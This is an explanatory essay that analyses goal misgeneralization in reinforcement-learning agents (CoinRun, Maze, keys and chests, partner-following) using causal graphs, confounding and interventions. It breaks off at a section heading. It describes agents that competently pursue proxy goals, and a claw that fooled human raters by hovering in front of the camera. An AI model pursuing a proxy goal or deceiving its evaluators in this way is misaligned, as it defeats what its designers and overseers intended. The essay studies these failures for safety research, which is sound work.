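# Goal misgeneralization as confounding: what causal graphs of training environments explain and where they fail

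## What does it mean to explain a wrong learned goal by confounding?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

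One explanation, using a term from statistics, is that reaching the coin and reaching the end were "confounded" in training, and the network learned the wrong goal. Readers need some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and causal graph theory to judge this explanation.

### Policies, rewards and two ways to fail

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. At each step the agent observes a state s (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action a. Its policy π(a | s), here a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens; in CoinRun, the agent gets 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and training changes the network's weights to raise the expected return.

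That expectation depends on which situations come up. In CoinRun, a program called the level generator samples each level, which is a game map with obstacles and a coin. The mix of situations the agent meets while it learns is the training distribution, and the mix it meets afterwards is the deployment distribution. A policy can earn a high return in training and a poor one in deployment.

An agent can fail in a new environment by acting incompetently or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures with a single agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, a partner bot often visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it acted incompetently and got stuck near the top of the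 map. When they swapped in a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. The skilled failure was worse, because the agent scored far below zero, while an idle or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The two failures also need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, where one predicts the consequences of its actions and the other predicts reward. Better predictions of consequences should reduce incompetence. But if the reward predictions are systematically wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at achieving the wrong goal.

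### The 2022 definition and its two conditions

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent trained on a reward function R earns little reward after some aspect of the environment changes, because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. The word "appears" limits the definition to behaviour. Their formal version compares goal-directed with undirected explanations of what the agent does. Shah and colleagues likewise require no inner representation of a goal, but they add that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that could not reach a coin in mid-level, even after a little extra tuning, would count as incompetent.

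Low return alone therefore proves little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a practical check that uses distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse on the intended one. The researchers scored their policies on ordinary levels, and then on distinguishing levels with a proxy reward that they had never used in training. In two maze tasks, the policies did well on ordinary levels and the trends in proxy return mirrored those in true return, which showed that the policies had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

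Langosco and colleagues name two conditions without which the failure cannot arise:

1. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills. Otherwise the algorithm tends to memorize action sequences, and in a new setting the agent simply breaks down.
2. Some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training and come apart from it later. The policy did earn high reward in training, so whatever it pursues must have gone along with reward there.

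They call both conditions weak, because almost every real task meets them, and stress that the two together are not enough. Whether a network learns the proxy also depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of its architecture and training algorithm to produce some solutions rather than others. For instance, a network may learn a proxy because it is simpler to detect than the intended goal or appears more often.

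A recent experiment on language-model agents is relevant to both the first condition and the insufficiency. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a web search tool and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They attached an irrelevant tag, such as a made-up web-index label, to every factual question. On a school mathematics test set, the agent then called the search tool on 40.1 percent of problems with the label and on 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. Code-like tags on the mathematics problems produced hardly any needless Python calls on factual questions. The agent had learned the factual task (accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent) but had made almost no progress on the mathematics, so in the second case it had learned little that the tags could misdirect.

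Skill and correlation did not fully determine how much the agent searched needlessly, though. When the researchers put code-like tags on the factual questions, the tags matched the task just as reliably and the agent learned the task well, but needless searching rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. It is also debatable whether needless searching amounts to a wrong goal. Accuracy on the school problems was 83.0 percent with the web-index label and 84.4 percent without it, so the agent mostly ran unnecessary searches and then answered about as well as before.

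### How this differs from a wrongly specified reward

In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is correct. A reward function is misspecified when it doesn't match what the designers actually prefer. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained on human feedback to grab a ball, but learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked like it was grabbing it. The human supervisors rewarded this, so the policy scores highly on the reward that trained it. The coin agent, by contrast, scores badly on its training reward when the coin is moved, because CoinRun rewards reaching the coin wherever it is.

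Shah and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization using three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they build into the training signal, and the one that best describes the resulting behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the intended objective and the training signal, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the signal and the behaviour. Goal misgeneralization arises because correct feedback can fit several goals.

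In practice, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues give the possible example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. They could not tell which problem this was, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward was at fault.

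### Causal graphs, with a barometer

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it affects directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses a standard example. A drop in air pressure makes the column in a barometer fall, and it also brings storms:

reading ← pressure → storm

This shape is a fork, and pressure is the common cause, or confounder. The following numbers, invented for illustration, describe 1,000 days.

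| Air pressure | Days | Barometer falls | Storms | Barometer falls and storm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 190 | 120 | 114 |
| Normal | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All days | 1,000 | 230 | 160 | 116 |

Storms follow on 116 of the 230 days with a falling barometer, so P(storm | reading falls) is about 50 percent. On the other 770 days, the probability of a storm is about 6 percent. Someone who only wants to know whether to take a coat can rely on the barometer.

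Suppose someone forces the column down by hand every day. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, write this as do(reading = falls) and represent it as surgery on the graph, which removes every arrow into the variable that the person sets. Pressure no longer determines the reading, but storms still come on 160 days in 1,000. So P(storm | do(reading = falls)) is 16 percent, and forcing the column up gives the same probability. Conditioning on a reading, by contrast, selects the days on which it occurred without changing what causes it.

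The second number can sometimes be worked out without touching the barometer. The correlation between reading and storm travels along a back-door path, a path between two variables that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. Holding pressure fixed blocks this one. Among low-pressure days, storms follow 60 percent of the time whether the barometer fell (114 of 190) or not (6 of 10). On normal days the rate is 5 percent either way. Weighting each rate by how common that pressure is gives what Pearl and colleagues call the adjustment formula:

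P(storm | do(reading falls)) = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.16

The other relevant causal structure is the chain, as in smoking → tar in the lungs → cancer, where tar is a mediator. If smoking acts only through tar, then holding tar fixed removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as holding pressure fixed removes the correlation between the reading and the storm. The two structures differ under intervention, because making people smoke does change how many get cancer.

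Strictly, confounding always concerns a particular cause and a particular outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that the formal definition depends on whether the outcomes that would follow under each value of the cause are independent of the value that actually occurred. They reject the older practice of calling any prior variable that correlates with both cause and outcome a confounder, because controlling for some such variables introduces bias. Discussions of machine learning often use the term even more loosely, for the misleading feature itself, which amounts to calling the barometer the confounder. Here, "confounder" means the common cause.

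Adjustment compares falling with steady readings at the same pressure, so it also needs both to occur at each pressure. This condition is called positivity, and it requires every combination of values one wants to learn about to have a nonzero chance of appearing. With a perfect barometer, no low-pressure day would have a steady reading, however many days were recorded. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (2024) distinguishes between combinations that could occur but are missing from the data and combinations that cannot occur. Only the first kind can turn up in a larger sample. A level generator that always puts the coin at the end rules out the combinations that matter, those with the coin elsewhere. The same article warns that where positivity fails, causal diagrams are of limited use even if nothing is confounded.

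### The confounding account

Let G be the feature that the intended goal refers to (where the coin is) and Q the feature that the proxy refers to (where the level ends). On the confounding account, first, something in the training environment, C, causes both features, so that G ← C → Q. Second, because G and Q are correlated in training, a policy that pursues either one earns nearly the same return. Third, the network comes to rely on Q. When deployment changes C, or sets G in some other way, the correlation disappears and the policy keeps pursuing Q.

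Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give a formal model close to this. In their example, a self-driving car sees heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night. The sun and human activity, which the car does not observe, drive both brightness and traffic, and neither of these affects the other. A policy that has learned the correlation can fail on a night when a special event crowds the roads. In their model the hidden cause acts on features of the state and never on the reward function, so the model suits a case where the reward was always correct. The tool-use experiment has a hand-built version of the same structure, in which the type of question determined both the tag and whether a search would help.

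Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, connect this kind of error to goal misgeneralization directly. A model that mistakes what causes what, in matters that touch its goals, may competently bring about changes that earn no reward. They imagine a man who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun shines. Given shorts, he buys ice cream with probability 90 percent in sunshine and 25 percent otherwise. A model that never observes the weather has to average the two. If 80 percent of his shorts-wearing days are sunny, the average is 77 percent; somewhere gloomier, with 20 percent, it is 38. More data from the first place will not give the right figure for the second. (Their own formula weights by how often the sun shines overall, which is strictly the answer for shorts put on by order. The conclusion survives the correction.)

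The coin agent differs from these examples because the coin is visible on the screen. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two problems that are often both called "confounding". In the first, the agent's observations include a misleading feature alongside the useful ones. In the second, a hidden variable drawn at the start of each episode determines which action is best, so the same action in the same state can have different results. CoinRun as described is an example of the first problem.

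Nor does the graph explain the network's choice. In a fork, G and Q have symmetrical positions, and nothing in the arrows favours the end of the level over the coin. That the network relies on Q is an extra premise, and the account needs several others:

1. The two features share a cause. A proxy might instead be a step on the way to the intended goal, which makes the graph a chain.
2. Training resembles watching the barometer. But a reinforcement learning agent acts, and its actions set some of the variables themselves.
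3. The correlation belongs to the environment. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies policy confounding, in which the agent's own behaviour shapes what it observes and so creates correlations with reward that fail off its usual paths.
4. Training contains too few distinguishing levels to separate the goals, which leaves open how many would be enough.
5. The intended goal is a variable in the graph. Air pressure certainly is one; what the designers wanted may not be.
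6. There is a definite answer to the question of which feature the network uses, and behaviour or the network's internals can reveal it.
7. Q is spurious whatever the agent is going to meet next. The barometer is a good guide for someone packing a coat and a useless lever for someone trying to prevent storms, so this premise may need a named deployment before it has a truth value.

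## What causal graph lies behind the coin experiment?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure how well an agent plays levels it has never seen. The character starts at the far left of a strip of platforms and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

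### Training and test

Langosco and colleagues used a later and harder version of the game from Procgen, a set of 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the set. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a year before the 2022 paper. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin, which gave a reward of 10, lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. In the test, the coin appeared at a random place the agent could reach.

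The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level, but it often missed. Reaching the end does not finish the level. In Shah and colleagues' published recordings of their own replication, the agent reaches the end and then runs out of time with no reward. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) train a similar agent and show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

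The test levels were also new to the agent, so two things changed at once. New levels alone probably explain little of the failure. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 16,000 levels of the original game, using a network from the same family. The agents completed 98.0 percent of those levels and 97.8 percent of unseen ones. That version was easier because it displayed the character's speed on the screen, but the 2021 agent trained on six times as many levels.

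### How completely did the agent ignore the coin?

Koch and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of training levels, and tested all of them with randomly placed coins. They counted failures of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures of goal, where it missed the coin and reached the end. Failures of goal became rarer as the share of levels with random coins rose, and 2 percent, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, was already enough for a marked improvement.

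A character that runs and jumps through a level will hit some coins whatever it is pursuing, so the raw rate of misses is hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a baseline in which the coin was invisible and any contact with it was an accident. Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin must have had some effect on its behavior.

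Other teams found less evidence that the agent responds to the coin. Shah and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm and averaged over ten training runs, found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They concluded that it touched coins only by chance. The agent of Armstrong and colleagues collected the coin in 59.13 percent of random-coin levels, while a simple script that always moved right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.50 percent. They attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Their script is a weaker comparison than an invisible coin because it differs from the agent in skill as well as in how it responds to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues also scored their agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of rates cannot be compared directly.

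The coin therefore had little influence on an agent trained without random coins, and in some versions of the experiment perhaps none. A graph of the original experiment should keep an arrow from the coin to the agent's actions, even if the effect is weak.

### Building the graph

The graph has seven variables, here in the order in which the game settles them:

1. **Level layout.** In the 2018 game, a number called a seed fixes each level completely. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which then influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how common obstacles are.
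2. **Wall position.** The number and length of the sections determine how far right the level extends.
3. **Coin position.** In training, this is always the place beside the wall.
4. **Actions.** At each step the agent receives a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with the character at its centre, and chooses a move. Arrows run into the actions from everything that can appear in the picture, including the wall and the coin.
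5. **Path.** The actions determine where the character goes, within the limits that the platforms and walls impose.
6. **Contact with the coin.** This depends on the path and the coin position together.
7. **Reward.** Only contact with the coin affects it.

The graph has no arrow directly from the wall to the reward, because the game gives no reward for reaching the end. The graph also represents a whole episode with one set of variables. In the game, each move changes the next picture, which affects the next move, so a full graph would repeat the actions and the path at every time step.

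The arrows into the actions are the least certain part of the graph. On a long level, both the wall and the coin can be out of view for much of the run, and an agent can do fairly well without seeing either. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its view of the game blanked out, it scored about 5 out of 10, so it collected the coin in about half of ordinary levels. Koch and colleagues suggest that the network favoured running to the end because "move as far right as possible" is such a simple rule for choosing actions. If they are right, the proxy is a direction of travel more than a place, and the wall position only stands in for it. A later test with a wall that the agent could pass through supports this reading.

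### Two ways to draw the same training data

The wall and the coin always go together in training, and two different graphs would produce this. In the first drawing, the layout is a common cause of both, which makes a fork:

```
wall position ← level layout → coin position
wall position, coin position, level layout → actions
actions, wall position, level layout → path
path, coin position → contact with coin → reward
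```

In the other drawing, the layout determines the wall and the wall determines the coin, which makes a chain. Only the top line changes:

```
level layout → wall position → coin position
```

CoinRun adds no randomness when it places the coin, so its levels cannot show whether the graph is a fork or a chain. With a little randomness, enough levels would distinguish the two, because the fork makes the wall and the coin independent given the layout, while the chain makes the layout and the coin independent given the wall. Without it, both conditions hold. Suppose that walls stand at columns 40, 60 and 80, and coins at columns 39, 59 and 79. Among levels with the same layout, neither the wall nor the coin varies, so they cannot be correlated. Among levels with a wall at column 40, every coin is at column 39, however much the platforms and obstacles differ. Adding more levels would not change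 either result.

Moving the wall would show whether the fork or the chain is right. If we shifted a level's wall from column 40 to column 60 and changed nothing else, the coin would stay at column 39 under the fork and move to column 59 under the chain.

The two drawings give the end of the level different roles. In the fork it resembles the barometer reading, a sign of where the coin is that has no influence on it. In the chain it is a cause of where the coin is, and the coin position is a mediator between the wall and the reward. Someone who moved the wall would move the reward along with it. The confounding account needs a common cause of the two features, and only the fork has one. (Whether even the fork shows confounding in the strict sense is a further question, since the agent chooses its own path.)

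### Where the program puts the coin

Published descriptions of the game narrow down the possible causal graphs but don't settle which is right. According to Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun randomly varies the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles. The coin is not on this list and lies at the far right. So the generator makes no separate random choice for the coin, and the rest of the level determines where it goes.

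Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 paper gives the order of the steps, which would show whether the graph is a fork or a chain. A program could build the sections from left to right, keep count of the column it has reached, and write the coin into that column and the wall into the next. The graph would then be a fork, with the column count as the common cause. The program could instead fix the wall first and subtract one to find the coin's column, which would make the graph a chain. The code is open, so a programmer can check any given release by changing the line that places the wall and seeing whether the coin moves.

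The replication is more explicit about what determines the coin's position. Shah and colleagues altered the game so that they could set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. The program then drops the coin until it lands on something solid. A setting of 100 percent reproduces the original training levels. Level length is clearly a cause of the coin's position here, but the graph can still be drawn in two ways. If "level length" and "wall position" are two names for one variable, the graph is a chain. If the program computes the positions of both the wall and the coin from the length, the graph is a fork. Both graphs fit the same code, so the answer depends partly on which variables the person drawing the graph treats as distinct.

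### The test as an intervention

Moving the coin is an intervention, do(coin position = x). It removes the arrow into the coin position, which comes from the layout in the fork and from the wall in the chain, and leaves the wall where it was. The two graphs are then identical, so the coin test cannot distinguish them either, and an agent that runs to the end will miss the same coins under both.

In the real test, the researchers replaced the rule for placing the coin but did not make its position fully independent of the rest of the level, although the notation implies that they did. The coin had to be within reach, so the layout still limited where it could go. In the replication, the level's length also still affected the coin's position, because a coin 50 percent of the way along lies further right in a longer level.

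This shows that "correlated" is too loose a description of the training data. If a test always placed the coin exactly halfway along the level, walls at columns 40, 60 and 80 would go with coins at columns 20, 30 and 40, and the two positions would be perfectly correlated. An agent that runs to the end would still miss every coin that didn't happen to lie in its way. The correlation that matters is between two events, reaching the end and touching the coin, which always happened together in training because the coin was right beside the end wall.

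The agents trained with some random coins were exposed to the same intervention during training. In each level, a random switch determined whether the coin went beside the wall or elsewhere. Positivity failed when the coin went elsewhere in 0 percent of levels. At 2 percent, some levels had the coin elsewhere, and the agent sometimes missed the reward by running past the coin.

### The probabilities before and after

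The following numbers describe an agent that always heads for the end of the level. They are invented for illustration, except for the 590 rewarded test levels, which match the 59 percent that Armstrong and colleagues measured.

| What happens | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Agent dies or gets stuck without the coin | 50 | 50 |
| Agent hits the coin before the end | 0 | 560 |
| Agent reaches the end and the coin is there | 950 | 30 |
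| Agent reaches the end, having missed the coin | 0 | 360 |
| All levels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Levels with a reward | 950 | 590 |

In training, the agent reaches the end in 950 levels and earns the reward in all of them:

P(reward | reaches the end) = 950 / 950 = 1

After the intervention, it reaches the end in 390 levels and finds the coin there in 30:

P(reward | reaches the end, do(coin position = random)) = 30 / 390 ≈ 0.08

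Reaching the end perfectly predicts reward in the training data, but the intervention shows that reward never depended on reaching the end itself.

However, the fall from 1 to 0.08 overstates how badly the agent does. Collecting the coin ends the level, so an agent that hits the coin partway through never reaches the end. The calculation leaves out the 560 levels in which this happened and keeps all 360 in which the agent missed the coin. A complete graph would need an extra arrow from touching the coin to reaching the end. This arrow makes no difference in training, because both events happen at the same spot there.

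A fairer comparison conditions on what the agent is heading for, whether or not it arrives. Suppose a second agent heads for the coin wherever it is, and also fails in 50 of 1,000 levels.

| Policy | P(reward) in training | P(reward) after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the end | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Heads for the coin | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a reward of 10 per coin, both policies have an expected return of 9.5 in training, so the reward does not favor either one. After the intervention, the first policy's expected return falls to 5.9, while the second's stays at 9.5. The wrong goal therefore lowers the return by 3.6 on these levels, but the size of this loss depends on how often coins happen to lie in the agent's path. If the designers had put every test coin on a side platform away from the direct route, the first policy would have had the same goal but a return of zero.

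## Do the other documented cases have the same graph?

If confounding explains goal misgeneralization in general, it should explain more than the coin experiment. Four other published cases are described in enough detail to draw a graph. Langosco and colleagues built three of them from Procgen games. In the fourth, from Shah and colleagues, an agent followed its partner around a set of coloured spheres.

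Koch and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that their agents failed in different ways. They described the coin agent as substituting a simple direction of travel for the reward, and another agent as pursuing something useful only as a means to the reward. Their classification describes what each agent learned, while the graphs below show how the training environment linked the wrong goal to the reward.

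### Cheese in the corner of a maze

Procgen's Maze game generates a new maze for every level. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to find a piece of cheese, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Normally the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that it always put the cheese in the top-right corner, trained an agent on these mazes, and then tested it on the original game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

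The graph is close to the one for the coin:

```
corner position ← maze size → cheese position
corner position, cheese position, walls → actions
actions, walls → path
path, cheese position → contact with cheese → reward
```

As in CoinRun, the training levels cannot rule out a chain, in which the corner position determines the cheese position.

Even the fork depends on the mazes varying in size. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the game grid has 25 by 25 squares but some mazes fill only part of it, so the corner can be in different places on the screen. If every maze filled the grid, the corner would be the same square in every level. Its position would never vary, so it could not correlate with the cheese's position, and there would be no correlation for a common cause to explain. An agent could still learn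 to go to that square. Reaching the corner would still coincide with touching the cheese, but only because both happen on the same square.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square block in the top right, instead of in the exact corner. They varied the block's side length from 1 to 15 squares. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the block was large. A block with a side of 5 squares covers 4 percent of the full grid, and one with a side of 15 covers 36 percent.

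The larger blocks change the graph slightly. The cheese position now depends on a random draw and on the walls, because the generator can only place the cheese on a free square. Positivity holds for the free squares inside the block and fails outside it. With a block of size 5, an agent that walked to the corner and stayed there would often miss the cheese in training, so the agent had to respond to the cheese at close range. But it never saw a maze with the cheese in the bottom left, no matter how many mazes it trained on.

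Mini and colleagues tested the network trained with this block of size 5. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner either coincide or split at a single square, where the agent has to choose. Mini and colleagues kept the 5,239 of 10,000 mazes that forced such a choice and had the cheese outside the training block. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them.

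A statistical model using three distances in the maze correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responded to cheese it could see nearby.

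On the confounding account, the network comes to rely on the proxy feature, which here is the corner. This agent relied on both the corner and the cheese, to a degree that depended on the maze. The agent trained with the cheese in the exact corner may have relied on the corner much more, since nothing in its training required it to look for the cheese. "Confounder" fits this case about as well as it fits the coin. Maze size is a confounder if the generator uses it to compute the positions of both the corner and the cheese, but not if the generator places the cheese by looking up the corner's position.

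### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In the coin game and the first maze, the agent could be pursuing either a visible object or a place or direction. Langosco and colleagues designed a second maze experiment that tested colour against shape instead. In training, the goal was a yellow line at a random place in the maze. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reused their code. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, whereas an agent with no preference would choose it about half the time.

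(The 2021 report describes different objects. There, Koch and colleagues give the training object as a yellow gem and the test objects as a yellow star and a red gem. The agent again followed the colour.)

A fork is hard to draw here. Colour and shape are attributes of one object, and neither varied in training. The designers' choice of object determined both, but they made it once, before training, so unlike maze size, it doesn't vary between levels.

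Someone could find variation by looking at the squares within each picture. A square that contains the object has both yellow pixels and a line in it, and the other squares have neither. The presence of the object is then a common cause of the two visual features:

```
yellow in this square ← object in this square → line in this square
object in this square, path → contact with object → reward
```

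This graph is a fork, but it doesn't help to identify the mistake. In the coin graph, an arrow leads from the coin's position towards the reward and none leads there from the wall's position, which marks the coin as the intended feature. In the second maze, colour and shape have the same position in the graph. If the program rewards contact with the goal object whatever it looks like, painting the line red or bending it into a gem during training would have left the reward unchanged. By the test of intervention, then, neither attribute causes the reward, and both are only signs of the object.

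What separates them is a decision about objects that training never included:

| Object | In training? | Reward if the designers wanted yellow things | Reward if the designers wanted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Yellow gem | No | 10 | 0 |
| Red line | No | 0 | 10 |
| Red gem | No | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row has data, and the two goals coincide there. The agent's choice in 89 percent of trials was a misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but it was what they wanted if they wanted yellow things. Koch and colleagues concede the same about their version, calling the choice undesirable provided the agent's job is to collect gems.

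In the coin test, the moved coin is still a coin, so the training rule still determines the reward. But in the second maze, the researchers replaced the rewarded object with two new ones, and the rule as the agent experienced it does not determine what either is worth. A generator that chose colour and shape independently and rewarded only lines would have settled this. The graph would have an arrow from shape to reward and none from colour. But that would be a different training environment, in which an agent that chased yellow objects would lose reward.

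### Keys and chests

The third experiment is a maze with keys and chests, an idea Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. When the agent touches a key, the key goes into its inventory. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and Langosco and colleagues reversed that ratio in the test.

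The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the top right of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The graph has a new shape:

```
actions, keys in level → keys collected
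actions, keys collected, chests in level → chests opened → reward
```

Collecting keys is a real cause of the reward. It mediates between the agent's movements and the opening of chests, so no common cause is needed to explain why keys and reward went together in training. If someone had slipped an extra key into the agent's inventory during training, the agent could have opened one more chest and earned more reward. An extra key would not have this effect if keys and reward were correlated only through a common cause, as a barometer reading and the weather are.

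The value of a key changed between training and test. For an agent that has time to visit every chest it can open,

chests opened = min(keys collected, chests in level)

In a training level with 5 keys and 10 chests (the numbers are invented, but the ratio is the real one), each key opens one more chest, so every key is worth collecting. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, the causal graph still has an arrow from keys to chests opened, but only the first five keys open a chest, so the other five are worth nothing. Statisticians call this effect modification, meaning that the size of a cause's effect depends on another variable, here the number of chests.

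The agent's return was much lower in the test than in training, but the difference measures the reward lost to the wrong goal only if both sets of levels allow the same number of chests to be opened. An agent that gathered all ten keys, including the surplus ones, could still open all five chests and get the full reward, only later. Koch and colleagues point out that this delay lowers the return when later rewards count for less. The agent's trips towards the inventory display are better evidence of a wrong goal, because they could not open any chests and used up time in which the agent could have opened the remaining ones. These trips probably had little chance to appear in training, where chests were plentiful and keys would not have piled up in the inventory.

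Pursuing keys was a sound strategy in training for a causal reason, so "confounder" is the wrong word for this case. The agent kept pursuing keys after they became plentiful. A grid game by Shah and colleagues, in which shields are useful only while monsters are around, has a similar structure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses later versions of the maze and key tasks. Its definition of a distinguishing level covers both these cases and the forks, because it compares the best policies under the two goals without referring to causes.

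### Following a partner

The agent that followed its partner comes from *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted an agent that could learn a task by watching someone else do it. At the start of each episode, the program scatters at least four spheres over a landscape and randomly chooses the order in which the agent must visit them. The agent cannot see the order. It earns +1 for each correct visit and −1 for each wrong one, and the first visit always earns +1.

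The order is a cycle that works in both directions, so an agent that guesses at random has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of picking a correct one, where n is the number of spheres. With five spheres, this is 1 in 12. In training, an expert bot that knew the order accompanied the agent part of the time.

```
correct order → partner's path → agent's actions → agent's path
correct order, agent's path → reward
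```

The correct order causes the partner's path, because the programmers wrote the bot to follow that order, and it also determines which visits earn a reward. The graph is therefore a fork, like the barometer graph. The order corresponds to air pressure, the partner's path to the barometer reading, and the reward for a given visit to the storm. There is no competing chain, because sending the bot along a different route would not change the rewarded order. The partner's path can affect the agent's reward only by influencing where the agent goes.

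Bhoopchand and colleagues tested that influence with a method from research on animal learning. Both directions around the cycle earn the same reward, so they had the bot demonstrate one direction in some episodes and the opposite direction in others. An agent that worked out the order for itself would have no reason to prefer the bot's direction. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed followed the bot's direction.

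Shah and colleagues later replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. Under the reward rule, an agent that follows the expert through 20 visits earns 20. An agent that follows the anti-expert earns 1 for the first visit and loses 1 on each of the other 19, for a total of −18, so it would do better to stop after the first sphere.

This replacement was not quite the intervention do(partner's path = x), which would remove the arrow from the order to the partner's path. A bot can reliably avoid the correct next sphere only if it has access to the order, so the arrow remained, with its effect reversed. In principle, the agent could have used the anti-expert's path to rule out wrong moves. A bot that moves at random comes closer to removing the arrow, and Shah and colleagues also tested one.

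According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier report on the same project, the agent kept following a bot that led it correctly for 900 steps and then went wrong, even though the correct route had just been earning rewards in the same episode. If the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent continued along that route alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. When the researchers added random noise to the bot's movements, which training had never included, the agent could still work out the route and remember it until the noise exceeded 30 percent.

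But the fork does not explain everything about this agent, because the same fork also produced an agent that stopped relying on its partner. The researchers measured reliance with a score for cultural transmission:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. The formula gives about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert and about 0.75 for one that follows perfectly but remembers nothing, because that agent matches the expert's score when the expert stays and earns half as much when the expert leaves halfway. It gives about 1 for an agent that also remembers the route.

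When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent only on small, empty worlds with four spheres, CT rose towards 1 and then fell back towards 0, while the agent's reward kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by trial and error, and it then followed that order more efficiently than the expert bot did. The bot was as accurate as ever, so its path still predicted the reward.

The agent that Shah and colleagues tested had a different training programme, which made the worlds harder when CT rose above an upper threshold and easier when it fell below a lower one. In one run this kept CT between 0.75 and 0.85. The network also had an extra training task, predicting where its partner was. The agent was never rewarded for following, but other parts of the training encouraged it. Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as navigating to the rewarding spheres and the wrong goal as imitating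 the demonstration. The people who built the agent were trying to produce imitation, although they too count its copying of wrong routes as a failure.

### The structures side by side

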